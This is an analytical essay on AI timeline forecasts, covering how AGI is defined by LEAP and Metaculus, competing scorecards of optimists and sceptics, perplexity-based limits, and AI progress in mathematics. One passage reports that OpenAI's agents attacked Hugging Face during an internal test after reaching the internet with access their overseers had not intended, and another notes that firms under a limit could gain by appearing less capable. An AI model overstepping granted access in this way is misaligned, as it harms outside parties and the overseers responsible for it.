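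The deadline is a smaller problem. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, but the team publishes in October, so next year's edition may have to grade it almost three months early. This year's edition had a similar problem with a 2025 forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections. The team marked it as a partial in October because the elections had not been held yet.

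Lee offers two defences of Benaich. The first is that the forecast may have been meant more to mark the report's tenth anniversary than as a serious estimate. This is plausible, since Benaich highlighted three of the nine forecasts in his launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026* (2026), and didn't mention this one. The second is that leaving the definition blank could be honest, since whoever picks the definition more or less picks the date. This is weak, because someone who believes that can give a date for each of two or three definitions. Lee proposes judging AGI by how far AI has become part of daily life, using criteria such as trust and invisibility, but I can't see how anyone would put a date on those.

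Benaich's sixth forecast, from the same list, uses a better milestone. He predicts that an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Lee rates this as hard to grade because someone has to decide what counts as beating. But the dispute would be limited to the meaning of "beat," and the event is close to what the AI Futures Project means by a superhuman AI researcher.

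### A strict definition and a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute took much more care over its definition. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

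- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Almost every phrase in this definition pushes the date back. "Every" means that AI could outdo nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants and still not count as AGI if it lagged in one obscure office job. "Commercially available" excludes systems that companies keep for internal use, and the most capable systems tend to be internal. An AI that did brilliant research but cost six times a scientist's salary would fail the cost requirement, even though many governments would pay that much.

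The institute asked the panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. The answers are therefore only indirect forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

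It is easy to quote 2050 without the "if", and the institute's own heading does so. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives the overall chance:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because each published number is the median of many people's answers, and the medians may come from different people. Still, leaving the condition out of the heading makes the date about seven years earlier, which is a large difference.

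The definition is also inconsistent. A footnote to the same post describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human is harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, but covering the vast majority of tasks is easier than covering 90% of the tasks in every occupation. A scorer in the 2040s would have to find out which version the panel was shown.

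The vote gives the question a definite answer, which a claim like "AGI 2027" lacks. It also makes the forecast partly about the panel. People may not agree that AGI exists until years after it does, and the panel's membership will have changed many times by 2050, if LEAP still exists then.

Questions about votes are also easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the EA Forum, concerns an earlier question that asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid". LEAP had presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even though they see almost no chance of a majority. The LEAP team corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks directly for the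 chance of a majority.

### Two sets of tests from 2020

Metaculus has tried to define its AI milestones with as little opinion as possible. In 2020 it opened two questions, one on the first "weakly general" AI and one on the first "general" AI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. The tests are specific, as the copy of the second question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows.

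| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot award | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Questions | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | an average of 90% on a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects |
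| Technical skill | the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a suitable robot |

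The four weaker tests seemed hard in early 2020, when Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in about 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick thought AI had passed three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-3 had passed the pronoun puzzles, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the video game. GPT-3 came out in the same year as the question, and hardly anyone now thinks that passing one of the four tests put it a quarter of the way to general intelligence.

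Mollick's three passes came from three different models, and the question requires one system. A newer model could presumably pass all three tests, but the question allows no more than ten SAT papers in the training data, a limit meant to stop developers from training for the test. Companies now train general models on a large part of the internet, so the models have very probably seen more than ten, though outsiders can't check. The question also requires the system to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and no AI company stands to earn much by teaching its best model to do that.

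In late October 2026, both questions were still open. The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The lower end of the first range had already passed, so the crowd was putting about a quarter of its probability on past dates. Some users had probably not updated their forecasts. But the answer can also be a past date, because the rules count from the day developers first described the system in public, even if the judges accept it later. Some users may therefore have thought that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had tested it yet.

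The forecast has also moved later. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that the median in March 2025 was October 2026. After nineteen months, the median date was almost 11 months later, even though AI had improved enormously over that period. Forecasters now seem to be predicting when someone will make the effort to finish the tests.

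Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a better question, but its requirement that the system assemble a model car probably determines the forecast date, since software has improved much faster than robots have. In February 2025, the median forecast was April 2030. A year later it was April 2033, and by October 2026 it had moved almost two and a half years earlier.

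A third Metaculus question is about how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for general AI. This calculation is rough, because medians don't strictly add up and far fewer people answered the third question. Although "general AI" is a strange name for something that arrives after superintelligence, the order is possible, because a machine could outthink everyone alive and still be bad at handling small plastic parts.

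### The same people, twenty years apart

LEAP's experts and Metaculus users give dates about 20 years apart for what both call general AI or AGI. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast ends in 2036, while the middle half of the experts' forecast begins in 2039. This gap makes the experts look much more sceptical.

Some of the gap may be real disagreement. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who expect AGI soon may be more eager to take part. Timing also matters, because LEAP's panel answered in the spring, before the summer's rapid progress and before METR published evidence in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The panel's members might well give earlier dates now.

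The same people give very different dates for different milestones. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050, but they gave a 50% chance that by 2030, 20 years earlier, an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Broadly the same crowd answered the two Metaculus questions, and the dates are about three years apart. Kokotajlo's August median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was November 2027, which is near the date for the weaker Metaculus question and 23 years before LEAP's date for AGI. Because his milestone differs from LEAP's, readers can't tell from those two dates how much he and the panel disagree.

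A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that forecasters expect general AI in 2027, 2030 or 2050. Anyone who wants to make it sound near or far can choose a source accordingly.

### Judging, mattering and training

The tests that are easiest to judge tend to matter least. Anyone can count the rooms an AI has explored in a video game, but people could argue for years over whether AI had reached the takeover threshold that matters to Ord.

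Easy tests are also easy to train for, as the commenter on the "weak" AGI question pointed out, and a score raised this way is a worse guide to anything else. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some forecasters gave such training as a reason to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They noted that Anthropic often put the test first in its announcements and that some people in the industry had the job of raising the score. The median forecast was still too high, at 88% against a best result of 81% for the year, so scores can fall short of forecasts even on a test that companies care about.

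Tests become less useful as models improve, as well as when developers train for them. Benaich writes that models are nearing the ceilings of benchmarks within months when those benchmarks were meant to challenge them for years, and much of that is real improvement. A forecast made in 2020 had to use tests that were hard in 2020. If the forecast runs for ten years, those tests will probably be trivial or irrelevant by the end.

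A judge can make a milestone harder to game by keeping the questions secret, or by drawing them at random after the deadline from work that people actually need done. Another partial remedy is to choose a milestone that is hard to fake. A retailer could exaggerate how much AI influences its customers, but getting AI agents to complete 5% of its sales would take real work, and lying to shareholders about that figure would be risky. However, such milestones depend on customers and regulators as well as on what the AI can do.

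On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They proposed perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Measuring perplexity requires hardly any human judgment.

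Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability *p* to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model always gives the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. At one in two, the perplexity is 2. Anyone with the model and a text can calculate it without a panel or a model-car test. It also changes gradually, so nobody has to argue about a single threshold.

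Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he has little reason to be prejudiced against perplexity, since he was the lead author of the 2020 paper that made the scaling laws famous, and those laws concern how well models predict text.

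The last objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make the model much better at the tasks but no better at predicting text, so a company close to its limit could keep making its model more capable without changing its perplexity. Under a limit, a company gains by looking less capable than it is, whereas the usual worry is that companies will train for a test to look more capable. Even if nobody cheats, a measure of AGI could therefore be unsuitable for restraining progress despite being good for announcing it.

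Perplexity depends partly on the text, since a tax form is easier to predict than a poem. OpenAI proposed using it to set limits, not to date AGI. It would be a poor milestone for AGI because no particular perplexity value corresponds to being able to do a job.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to look for the right test of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone who watched the first bomb explode in 1945 knew it had worked, and the damage such a bomb could do to a city followed directly from the explosion. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as obvious, or its effects to follow as directly.

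Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI seems important because of its supposed effects, such as mass unemployment, sudden growth or a loss of human control, but that a definition has to describe the AI system, because the effects come later. The effects depend only loosely on the system. They also depend on whether firms reorganize their work around it, what the law allows and how much access people give it, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to take decades. So nobody can know on the day of release whether a system will transform the economy. People could sensibly call it AGI only in retrospect, and a company that announced AGI would be giving businesses and governments nothing to act on.

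Huang's announcement fits this description well, and the Metaculus forecasts also give it some support. The median forecast from 35 users was that the world economy would be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI, more than twice the usual rate. But the lower quartile was 3.4%, which is close to ordinary growth. Even people who forecast AGI as a hobby think there is a fair chance that it will hardly show in the statistics after five years.

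The argument is weaker where AI can have effects before the rest of the economy adopts it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which didn't depend on customers adopting anything. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that the agents did harm because they had reached the internet with reduced safeguards, and that this kind of power comes from access, which people can restrict. That seems right, but it is less reassuring when the people in charge hadn't meant to give the agents that access.

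AI research is the harder case for those who doubt there will be a threshold. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research within days. If each model then makes the next one arrive sooner, a handful of companies could cross something like a threshold well before most hospitals and law firms have changed their software. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the first step is under way. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it will lead to a sudden jump, and no definition of AGI will settle that.

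One way to accept much of the criticism is to replace AGI with several narrower milestones, as LEAP originally did. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes this approach as a substitute for assessing vague claims about concepts like AGI. A typical LEAP question was when self-driving cars would account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. Someone can look up that share, a company can't reach it by training a model for an exam, and it measures adoption, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan think matters. Benaich's first eight forecasts are similar.

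A company head could make a timeline claim useful by giving separate dates for specific milestones, such as AI completing a month-long research project without help, AI handling half of a large insurer's claims, and robots working unsupervised in ordinary homes. Listeners could then focus on the milestone that affects them without having to agree on which one counts as AGI.

People will probably still ask for a single AGI date. Even LEAP set out to avoid the concept of AGI, but within a year it had asked its panel about it.

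### Leaving it to a panel

People who insist on using the term "AGI" can let experts decide whether it has been reached. LEAP would rely on a majority of its own panel. For its general AI question, Metaculus accepts a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass the question's tests. Otherwise, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Accepting the developers' statement is surprisingly generous, since they have the most to gain from saying yes.

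An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit, as AI that could earn around $100 billion. An accountant could come close to judging whether that had been met, but a company might earn the money from advertising without any general intelligence. In October 2025 the two companies agreed to an arrangement, no longer in force, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so.

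This arrangement had one clear merit. OpenAI would have gained from an early finding that AGI had been reached and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. But the companies announced neither the panel's members nor a definition for them to apply. Without a definition, the choice of members would have largely determined the verdict, since a panel of people who think like Huang and a panel of people who think like Marcus would have disagreed about GPT-6 Astra.

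In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft's licence to the models lasts until 2032. OpenAI had not declared AGI before the change, so the panel never had a case to decide. Neither company has much reason to bring it a case now that the payments don't depend on its verdict.

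## Scorecards for optimists and sceptics

In autumn 2026, two public scorecards for AI forecasts gave nearly opposite results. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades predictions, had settled 5 of its 11 claims by 4 September, 1 as right and 4 as wrong (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who had been only slightly too optimistic.

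Someone who read only the Ledger would discount the next bold claim about AI, while a reader of Todd alone would take it fairly seriously. Both records contain few factual errors. They reach different verdicts mainly because they include different forecasts and use different definitions of a mistake.

### Eleven loud claims

The Ledger's stated aim is to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". Its four misses are Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists, Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code. Its one hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. A Google DeepMind model reached that standard in July 2025,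 scoring 35 points out of 42.

Widely repeated predictions tend to be extreme, because few people repeat a forecast that next year will look much like this one. All five settled claims predicted that something would happen. Only one of the eleven claims comes from a prominent sceptic, and it hasn't been settled yet. The 20% success rate is therefore a good reason to be wary of famous predictions, but it is not evidence of whether optimists or sceptics forecast better.

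The verdicts also leave out how confident the speakers were. Musk had said "probably" and Altman had said "may", and a forecast that something may happen isn't refuted when it doesn't. Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was above 16%, while his opponent, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had put it below 8%. Forecasts of exactly 16% and 8% would have Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.85. Yudkowsky did better, but calling his forecast a "hit" greatly overstates his confidence.

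Hinton's entry shows how criteria written after the fact can test a different claim from the one made. The Ledger added it in June 2026, ten years after he spoke and about five years after his deadline. Its test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, as shown by falling demand or headcount. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the Ledger scores the prediction as a miss. But Hinton had said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The test presumably came from his advice to stop training radiologists, which does imply something about jobs. However, hospitals could keep hiring radiologists after software became better at reading scans, if demand for scans grew or the law required a doctor's signature.

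Hinton might well have been wrong about performance too, since radiologists do much more than read scans, but a scorer who wanted to know how well he understood AI would still need to measure it. The entry's most prominent figure, a projected 25.7% increase in the supply of radiologists from 2023 to 2055, is even less relevant. The Ledger lists it as a measurement, although the prediction's deadline was 2021.

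Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the Hinton verdict "blind" and agreed with it. This sensibly guards against an editor who misreads a source or has a grudge, but two models can agree that the headcount rose without checking whether headcount was the right measure. The quotation from Hinton reveals the mismatch between his claim and that measure, but the Ledger labels the quotation as context that the models did not verify.

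The AI Forecast Ledger archives its evidence and publishes a dated history of each entry, including its withdrawal of the Hinton verdict for regrading in June. The list of claims is less stable. On 15 August it had 12 claims, including a pending forecast labelled "Agents earn revenue". In the September list, that claim was missing and two others had moved from "pending" to "on track".

### Todd's eighteen months

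Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype, so he has something to gain from finding that he was too cautious. But most of the forecasts he grades were numerical and made before the results came in, and he includes his own bad ones.

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, where he logged formal forecasts. The table gives the main results he reports, with Amodei's code forecast added for comparison. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The METR figures are for an 80% success rate. The last column gives a verdict based only on whether AI reached the stated level in time.

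| Forecast | What happened | Error | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | far too slow | hit |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | far too slow | hit |
| METR task length: 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 | too slow | hit |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue: $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | too slow | hit |
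| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | too fast | miss |

Todd did better on METR's measure. He forecast about six hours by the end of 2026, which still looked on track in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he gave and two were much too slow. Even *AI 2027*, which he ranks among the most accurate forecasts, was too low on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

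He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people forecast the best AI test scores of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result 72.6%. The forecasters' only large error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. People who answer such surveys probably follow AI more closely than most, but they had the same public information as Todd. His forecast of 32%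 for the end of 2026 was lower than theirs for the end of 2025.

Like the sceptics, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. A scorecard made up of economic questions would have favoured the cautious forecasters.

### How the same facts give two verdicts

The table counts every forecast that was too slow as a hit. If someone predicts that AI will score 32% by a certain date and it scores 94%, the forecast is a hit because AI did reach 32%. A prediction of 3% on FrontierMath would also have been a hit. A pass-or-fail list of claims that AI will do something by a deadline can therefore catch people who expected too much, but it gives people who expected too little credit for being right.

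Todd measures how far each forecast was from the result and in which direction, so underestimates count against a forecaster as much as overestimates. This is fairer when the forecast is a quantity, but less useful for a claim such as Musk's, because nobody has a scale for how close AI came to being smarter than any human.

Todd also allows company leaders some delay. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months actually took six to 18 months. On that basis, Amodei's March 2025 forecast about code could come true as late as September 2026, and by May 2026 it was close. The Ledger judged the forecast at its original deadline, when it was further from coming true.

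The rule could mean adding up to a year or multiplying the wait by up to three. Both give the same limit for a six-month forecast but very different limits for a longer one. Hinton's five-year forecast would run until 2022 with an extra year, or until 2031 if tripled. Musk made his forecast about 21 months before its deadline, so tripling would give him until mid-2029. A scorer who chooses the allowance after seeing the results can count almost anyone's forecast as correct.

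The choice of questions can favor one side. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a large 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which experts and superforecasters did about equally well. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. However, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI tests. Predicting no change would have been even less accurate on those tests.

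### A log that treats both sides alike

Some archives have selection rules that almost determine the result. Boys Who Cried AI's *Methodology & scope* sets the entry rules for a small collection of AGI predictions. A prediction can qualify if its date has passed, which the site explains as meaning that events have refuted the predictor or the predictor has retracted. A prediction that came true on time would probably not qualify under this rule.

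A fair log could fix a list of speakers in advance, perhaps ten company heads and ten prominent sceptics, and record every claim they make from then on that gives a date, including the unremarkable ones. It would also need a rule for dividing long statements into separate claims, because someone who expresses one belief in five sentences shouldn't be credited with five correct predictions.

The Predictions Observatory, a university project in Mexico, had to split 65 expert predictions about AI and law in 2025 into 141 separate claims, which it checked by hand. *Predictions Ranking Methodology* reports that the experts had given no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and that many of the claims were almost impossible to get wrong. The team could still grade the claims, but it had to decide what the experts had meant.

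The log's keepers should therefore add the criteria when they enter a claim, and give the speaker a chance to object. Hinton could then have said whether he meant scans or jobs. If a speaker gives no probability, the keepers should record that instead of supplying one. They should also record any allowance for delay or partial success from the start, since giving half credit for partial successes is enough by itself to raise the State of AI Report's record from 48% to 57%.

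The log should keep following a milestone after its deadline passes, because otherwise a forecast that was two months early looks the same as one that was 20 years early. It should also keep withdrawn claims visible, with the reason for withdrawing them. Printing the scores of the two simple rules from the 2022 tournament would also help. If a famous forecaster can't beat "no change", the questions may have been too easy or the forecaster may have had little to add.

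### What the sceptics said

Public sceptics have mostly given a scorer less to work with than the optimists have. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus named no event, date or probability of his own, but anyone who rejects a forecast is making a claim about the same event and date, so a scorer could apply the same test to both men. The scorer would still have to estimate Marcus's probability, but "pure fantasy" can hardly mean more than 10%, which would give him a Brier score of at least 0.81 if the forecast came true.

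Events since then count against his view. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model resolved a problem open since 1939, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

In a later post on X, Marcus made a different argument, that success on mathematics problems whose answers are easy to verify doesn't automatically carry over to everything else, and that nobody knows how many attempts failed. This is a reasonable objection to treating the mathematics results as proof of AGI, but it doesn't make "pure fantasy" a more accurate description of Schmidt's forecast, which was about mathematics. Marcus has been more precise elsewhere, as in his bet on AGI.

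According to the Ledger, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, thought in 2024 that human-level AI was a decade away. The Ledger lists this prediction as pending, though he gave no test or probability for it. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, he will clearly have been wrong. But if it still hasn't arrived in 2040, a judge would have to decide whether "a decade" meant about ten years, which would make him wrong, or at least ten, which would make him right.

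LeCun's better-known claim has no date. It concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 on the idea of reaching human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs: "This is just not going to happen." In a 2026 lecture he called the industry's reliance on that idea "complete BS", Brown University (2026) reports. He sounds very confident, but limiting the claim to "just" scaling up LLMs makes it hard to prove him wrong. AI companies now also train their models by reinforcement learning and run them in teams with access to tools. If one of these systems matched people at everything, LeCun could answer, perhaps rightly, that it was more than a scaled-up LLM. He could settle this in advance by saying which additions would still count as just scaling up.

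LeCun also has a financial interest. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that his new firm, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build AI that learns from video and physical interaction instead of text. He has indicated that the firm may not have a product for about five years. Investors would have little reason to wait that long if they expected LLMs to do everything by then, so he benefits from doubt about LLMs much as the heads of LLM companies benefit from excitement. FutureSearch offers the kind of numbers that LeCun's claims lack, giving a 15% chance that a model of his preferred type will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. Because this is FutureSearch's forecast, the outcome won't count for or against LeCun's own record.

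In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It granted that AI was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. The claim was about the present, so it had a clear date, but it included no test. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about three months later, and it made "nowhere near" very hard to defend for solving problems. Someone could still defend a weaker version of the claim, because mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and build theories around the answers.

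In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of people who say after each AI achievement that nobody ever doubted it, then name a harder one that would change their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI were solving Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize.

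A sceptic can have honest reasons for changing the test. Computers beat the best human players at chess without becoming much good at anything else, so people who had expected chess to require general intelligence were right to change their minds. The same could turn out to be true of mathematics. But a sceptic who had written down beforehand what would count as strong evidence would have to explain the change openly, and readers could judge the explanation.

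### A thirty-year wait that took two

The sceptical forecast that is easiest to check comes from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, to 20 November 2026.

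These researchers had named an event and given a median date for it, which implied a 50% probability that it would happen by then. They expected it to take about 30 years, but it took 23 months.

One surprise of this size doesn't prove that the forecast was foolish. If the chance of a solution were the same every year and reached 50% after 30 years, the chance in the first two years would be

1 − 2^(−2/30) ≈ 4.5%

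so even a good forecaster would occasionally be caught out like this. A lucky break is not a convincing explanation here, however. As djbinder notes, dozens of open problems fell within a few months, to AI alone or to people with heavy AI assistance.

Forecasters with newer information did no better. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 to a broader event, that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040. The experts disagreed widely about that date. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

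Whether the Riemann proof counts depends on the forecasting question. It clearly meets LEAP's test, since Claude at the very least substantially helped. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The proof may fail the first condition because of Alpöge's part in the work, and journals are slow to publish. The median Metaculus forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. Someone who had given the same low probability on both sites could be badly wrong on LEAP and still be doing well on Metaculus.

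The date of the first solution is also open to argument. In October, Todd relied on a solution to another Millennium problem that OpenAI had announced in September. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* covers the dispute that followed. Whether the date is September or November hardly matters for the 2054 forecast, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who had bet on October.

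### The case against giving a number

Some sceptics leave out probabilities on principle. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can work out the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases or tested theory to draw on, so the estimates rest on personal judgment alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing this judgment as a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. They add that a government that imposes burdensome restrictions owes people reasons they can examine, not a hunch.

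They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows any skill with very small probabilities. The mathematics of the Brier score supports this doubt. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, the error adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score. Reporting 1% when the truth is 0.01% overstates the risk by a factor of 100 but adds only about 0.0001. Reporting 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk a hundredfold and still have an excellent score.

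The same objections apply to AGI dates, though less strongly. Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, and no accepted theory says how much computing power it needs. Answers also depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the median date for machines that could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

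Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 older predictions gives sceptics some historical support. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those whose dates had not. The study also found no good evidence for the popular joke that people always predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

People sometimes cite research from that period as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public, as in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. If they mean Armstrong and Sotala's study, that is slightly wrong. The study compared the dates people predicted, and most of those dates hadn't arrived, so nobody could yet say who was more accurate. A prediction made in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away falls due between 2027 and 2037, and the median Metaculus forecast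 for general AI, November 2030, is inside that window. This rule of thumb had failed for decades, but it may have started to work at about the time people were mocking it. Later experts gave later dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policy involves forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. A government that leaves AI alone is betting that nothing terrible will happen soon, and one that restricts it is making the opposite bet. Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts survey, makes this argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks that many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that even if its exact figures were poor, the survey disproved a common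 belief that nobody working in AI was worried about it. But she calls the figures rough estimates, and would generally prefer people to respond with more careful analysis than to act on the exact numbers.

This answers only part of the objection. Decision-makers need some view of the future, but a minister could think "this might happen within ten years, so we should prepare" without attaching a percentage. A false 7% might even do harm if the minister treated it as precise and compared it with the risk of a flood.

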